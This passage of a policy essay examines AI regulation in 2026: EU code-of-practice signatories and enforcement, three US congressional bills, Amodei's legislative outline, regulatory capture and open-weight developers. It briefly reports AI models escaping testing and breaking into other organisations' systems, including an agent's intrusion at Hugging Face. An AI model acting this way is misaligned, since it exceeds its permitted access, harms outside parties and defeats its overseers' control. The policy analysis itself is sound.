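Meta refused to sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The drafters had tried to rule this out by describing the code as guidance that helps companies meet existing obligations "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". Kaplan still had a point, because the code's five-day deadline is stricter than the Act's "without undue delay". The extra detail should matter less to Meta than to a signatory, but Meta can't ignore it if officials compare its measures with the code's.

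xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It had objected to other parts of the code, especially the copyright chapter, as harmful to innovation. The Commission accepted the partial signature and noted that xAI would have to show by other adequate means that it met its transparency and copyright duties. Letting companies choose chapters brought in a frontier developer that might otherwise have stayed out entirely. It also let xAI avoid the paperwork it disliked most, though not the law behind it.

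By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, plus xAI. The Commission didn't explain the removal of eight little-known companies from the original list, but some may not have provided a general-purpose model at all. Three companies had joined: AI Studio Delta, Linagora and Black Forest Labs, a German company known for its image generators. Meta was still missing, as were Nvidia, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

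The list of signatories has the same weakness as the 2023 White House one, since it mixes frontier developers with companies that pose little risk. This does less harm here because the Act determines which developers must manage dangerous capabilities, regardless of who signs. Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company, takes on only the transparency and copyright duties unless it builds a model with systemic risk.

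### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Its fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before fining a company, it has to share its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The company can then appeal to the EU's Court of Justice. Anthropic received no preliminary findings before the Commerce Department's order in June.

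The start date favours companies with old products, because a newcomer's first model faces enforcement a year before an incumbent's old one. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains that the rules became enforceable in 2026 for new models but won't be enforceable until 2027 for models already on the market when the duties began. Few leading developers will gain much from this, because they replace their models every few months.

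The first test came in October, when the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's hacking incidents. These included OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and attacks on three organisations by a Claude model that had reached the internet during testing. The Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open in December or slip to January. As of 6 December, a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

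It isn't clear that the Act covers what happened. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law applies to models that escape during testing, and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disputed its reach. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The agent that attacked Hugging Face's servers was operating in the real world, though nobody had intended it to. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could also be treated as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

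Both companies have signed the whole code, so signing has not spared them the Commission's scrutiny. It may even have helped officials, who can compare a signatory's conduct with the safety framework it sent them and its promise to assess risks throughout a model's life. With a non-signatory, they would first have to decide what the Act itself requires.

Meta is a useful comparison because its Muse Spark 1.1 also broke into another company's systems during a safety test. Reports of the Commission's inquiry name only OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission may have a good reason for leaving Meta out, such as the scale of the incident or whether Meta offers that model in Europe, or it may have written to Meta without announcing it. If the Commission fines two signatories and never asks a non-signatory about a similar incident, other companies will reasonably wonder whether signing is a mistake.

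It is not yet known whether the Commission treats signatories and non-signatories alike. It had not announced a fine or a formal investigation by 6 December, and it has published no decision on whether Meta's alternative measures are adequate. Its guidelines allow officials to question non-signatories more closely, which is fair if the reason is that officials know little about them. It would be unfair if officials kept questioning Meta after it had given full answers.

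### Three American bills and Amodei's outline

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year to publish safety frameworks. It would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thought the override made it harmful overall. Alongside the mandatory duties, the draft included a voluntary federal programme for testing models (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*), so agreements like CAISI's would have continued.

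The parts about frontier models became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with Trahan among the cosponsors. Its requirements varied by developer size and included risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that she is still talking to Obernolte but he has not formally signed on to the new version.

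Two stronger proposals followed in December. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day.

In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. In November, he published an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The table compares this outline with the three congressional proposals.

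| Proposal | Who is covered | What is mandatory | What officials decide case by case |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Frontier developers; the July version set duties by size | Evaluation through independent verification organisations, but no binding federal safety standards | Whether to block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of the most advanced models | Government approval before release, with checks by independent verification organisations | Whether to approve each model |
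| SAFE AI Act, draft | Frontier developers | Government safety standards, safety frameworks, incident reports, and tests by government evaluators inside the company | Whether to block a release or halt a model in an emergency; how fast capabilities may grow |
| Amodei's outline | Frontier laboratories | Risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the company, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | Whether to block risky training |

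All three congressional proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, partly because it would require tests both before a company uses a model internally and before it releases the model. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against outsiders, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

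The MONITOR Act comes closest to the administration's present practice. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise that practice by turning informal approval into a legal requirement. Developers would then know they needed approval, but equal treatment would still depend on what standards officials applied and whether anyone could check them.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the Secretary could stop a company's model but would have few of the new standards to judge it by. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promise "strong government oversight and due process" and describe the emergency power as limited to serious and immediate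 danger. Those limits should apply from the first day, because developers would need them most before the rest of the law takes effect.

The FRONTIER Act would give officials the fewest decisions to make about individual companies, but verification organisations would have to make more. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that supports the idea, wants a "competitive market of independent verifiers", according to statements of support collected by Capitol Releases. Competition might make verifiers quicker and cheaper, but if developers can choose their own verifiers, it might also reward those that find the fewest problems. Two developers with equally dangerous models could then face different tests because they hired different firms. ARI therefore wants the government to do the checking until a healthy private market exists, and to approve every private assessor after that.

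None of the four proposals is close to becoming law. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that legislators had reached no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. Any bill that hasn't passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. Democrats will control the next Congress, which should help, though Trump could veto whatever they pass. Of the three current proposals, only the SAFE AI Act has formal support from both parties, and only one Republican supports it.

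### Does a law make obligations equal?

Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that independent monitors inside AI companies should be "a requirement of all companies", which only legislation could achieve. ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other groups similarly argued in a September letter to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

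A law solves the free-riding problem in its simplest form, because all five developers in the earlier example would have to join the review and none could do better by leaving. Whether a company is covered also depends only on whether it passes the threshold, not on whether a minister likes it or its chief executive has important connections.

But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a blueprint for federal rules, observes that mandatory assessment would have force only in proportion to CAISI's capacity to test models. If CAISI could test three models at a time and five developers finished theirs in the same month, two would have to wait. Under a licensing law they couldn't release their models in the meantime, so a shortage of staff could harm them more than it does under the present voluntary system. The institute also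 notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from scratch. Congress would have to fund the government testing, however.

Fixed costs are another source of inequality. Suppose a law requires frameworks, audits and reports that cost every covered developer $10 million a year. A developer with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.05% of it, and one with $510 million would spend about 2%. If the law covered only developers with revenue above $500 million, one with $490 million would spend nothing, even though its model might be just as dangerous as the others.

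European fines have a similar effect. The maximum is €600 million, or 3% of turnover, for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million, or 30%, for a company with a turnover of €50 million. A small company's lawyers will still take the maximum into account, even though the Commission has to keep actual fines proportionate.

The usual reply to concerns about the burden on smaller developers is to give them lighter duties, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act did. This spreads the cost more fairly but leaves more of the risk uncovered. A better reply is that a code can help small companies more than large ones. The EU code includes a ready-made form for documenting a model, which saves a start-up from paying consultants to design one, while Google could easily afford to design its own. Compliance also costs much less than training a frontier model, so a company that can afford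 the training can probably afford the audits, although one that has cheaply improved someone else's open model may not.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets its regulator to serve its interests, often by supporting rules that hurt smaller competitors. David Sacks, an investor who reportedly helped keep the June executive order voluntary, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown, so some of the industry's most powerful people were asking for restraint on everyone.

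Their motives deserve suspicion, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already employ people who write safety frameworks and deal with outside testers, so a law requiring frameworks and outside testing would cost them little more. According to ARI, each of the three has also published its own blueprint for federal legislation. In Europe, the experts drafting the code held separate workshops with model providers, and campaign groups complained that the largest companies had better access than anyone else.

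The wait of 60 to 90 days in Amodei's outline could unintentionally favour incumbents. It would apply when a model is much stronger, but it is unclear what the model must be stronger than. If the comparison is with the best model in the world, the wait falls on the leader, which may well be Anthropic. If it is with the developer's own last model, a small company that catches up in one leap has to wait, while a leader that improves in small steps does not. Legislators would need to choose the first meaning to avoid protecting the companies already in front.

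The evidence from Europe doesn't fit well with the charge that leading AI companies support regulation to protect themselves from start-ups. Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, objected to the code and refused to sign it, and the first companies in line for investigation are two of the industry's leaders. Amodei's outline would also let the government block Anthropic's own training runs, which is a large risk for the company to accept just to hinder start-ups.

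Industry can capture voluntary agreements too. Zuckerberg drafted the September accord over a few days, and the same companies discussed and signed it. A bill has a published text, hearings and opponents who can propose amendments, so a small developer at least has a chance to object. ARI accepts that developers' expertise should inform the rules but thinks companies that benefit from weak oversight shouldn't write them. It also wants penalties that aren't "subject to political whims". This is sensible because a regulator that is independent of the industry but obeys the president could still punish a company for criticising him.

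### Foreign and open-weight developers

A government can enforce a law only against companies it can identify and fine. The EU's rules apply to any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based, and many providers from outside the Union must appoint a representative there. A Chinese developer that sells access to European businesses therefore has revenue to lose if it breaks the rules. One that posts its weights online and has no European revenue has much less to lose, and officials cannot tell whether it complies from its absence from the code's list of signatories.

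Developers of open models are partly exempt from the EU's documentation duties, unless their models pose systemic risk. So the rules treat capable open and closed models alike on paper, but they would be harder to enforce for open models because nobody can recall published weights. The July 2025 guidelines also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the modification uses, as a rough guide, more than a third of the original training compute. Someone who used little compute to teach an open model to hack would therefore not normally have a provider's duties.

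American developers could fairly complain that they wait for approval while a competitor in Beijing doesn't. This is a reason to limit how long reviews take, but not to prefer voluntary agreements, since the competitor escapes those too. A government with a law can also put pressure on companies in its jurisdiction, such as the cloud providers that host foreign models and the businesses that buy them. This would shift part of the burden onto customers, some of whom chose open models because they couldn't afford the alternatives.

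On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (*We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, Prime Minister's Office). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had called in September for a bill.

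This order makes some sense because the G20 includes China and the United States, where nearly all the leading developers are, and a British law that affected only British companies would achieve little. But principles wouldn't give UK AISI the right to test models, whereas a domestic law could at least make testing a condition of selling them in Britain. Under Burnham's plan, UK AISI could lose early access to American models again, as it did in September, while diplomats are still discussing the compact.
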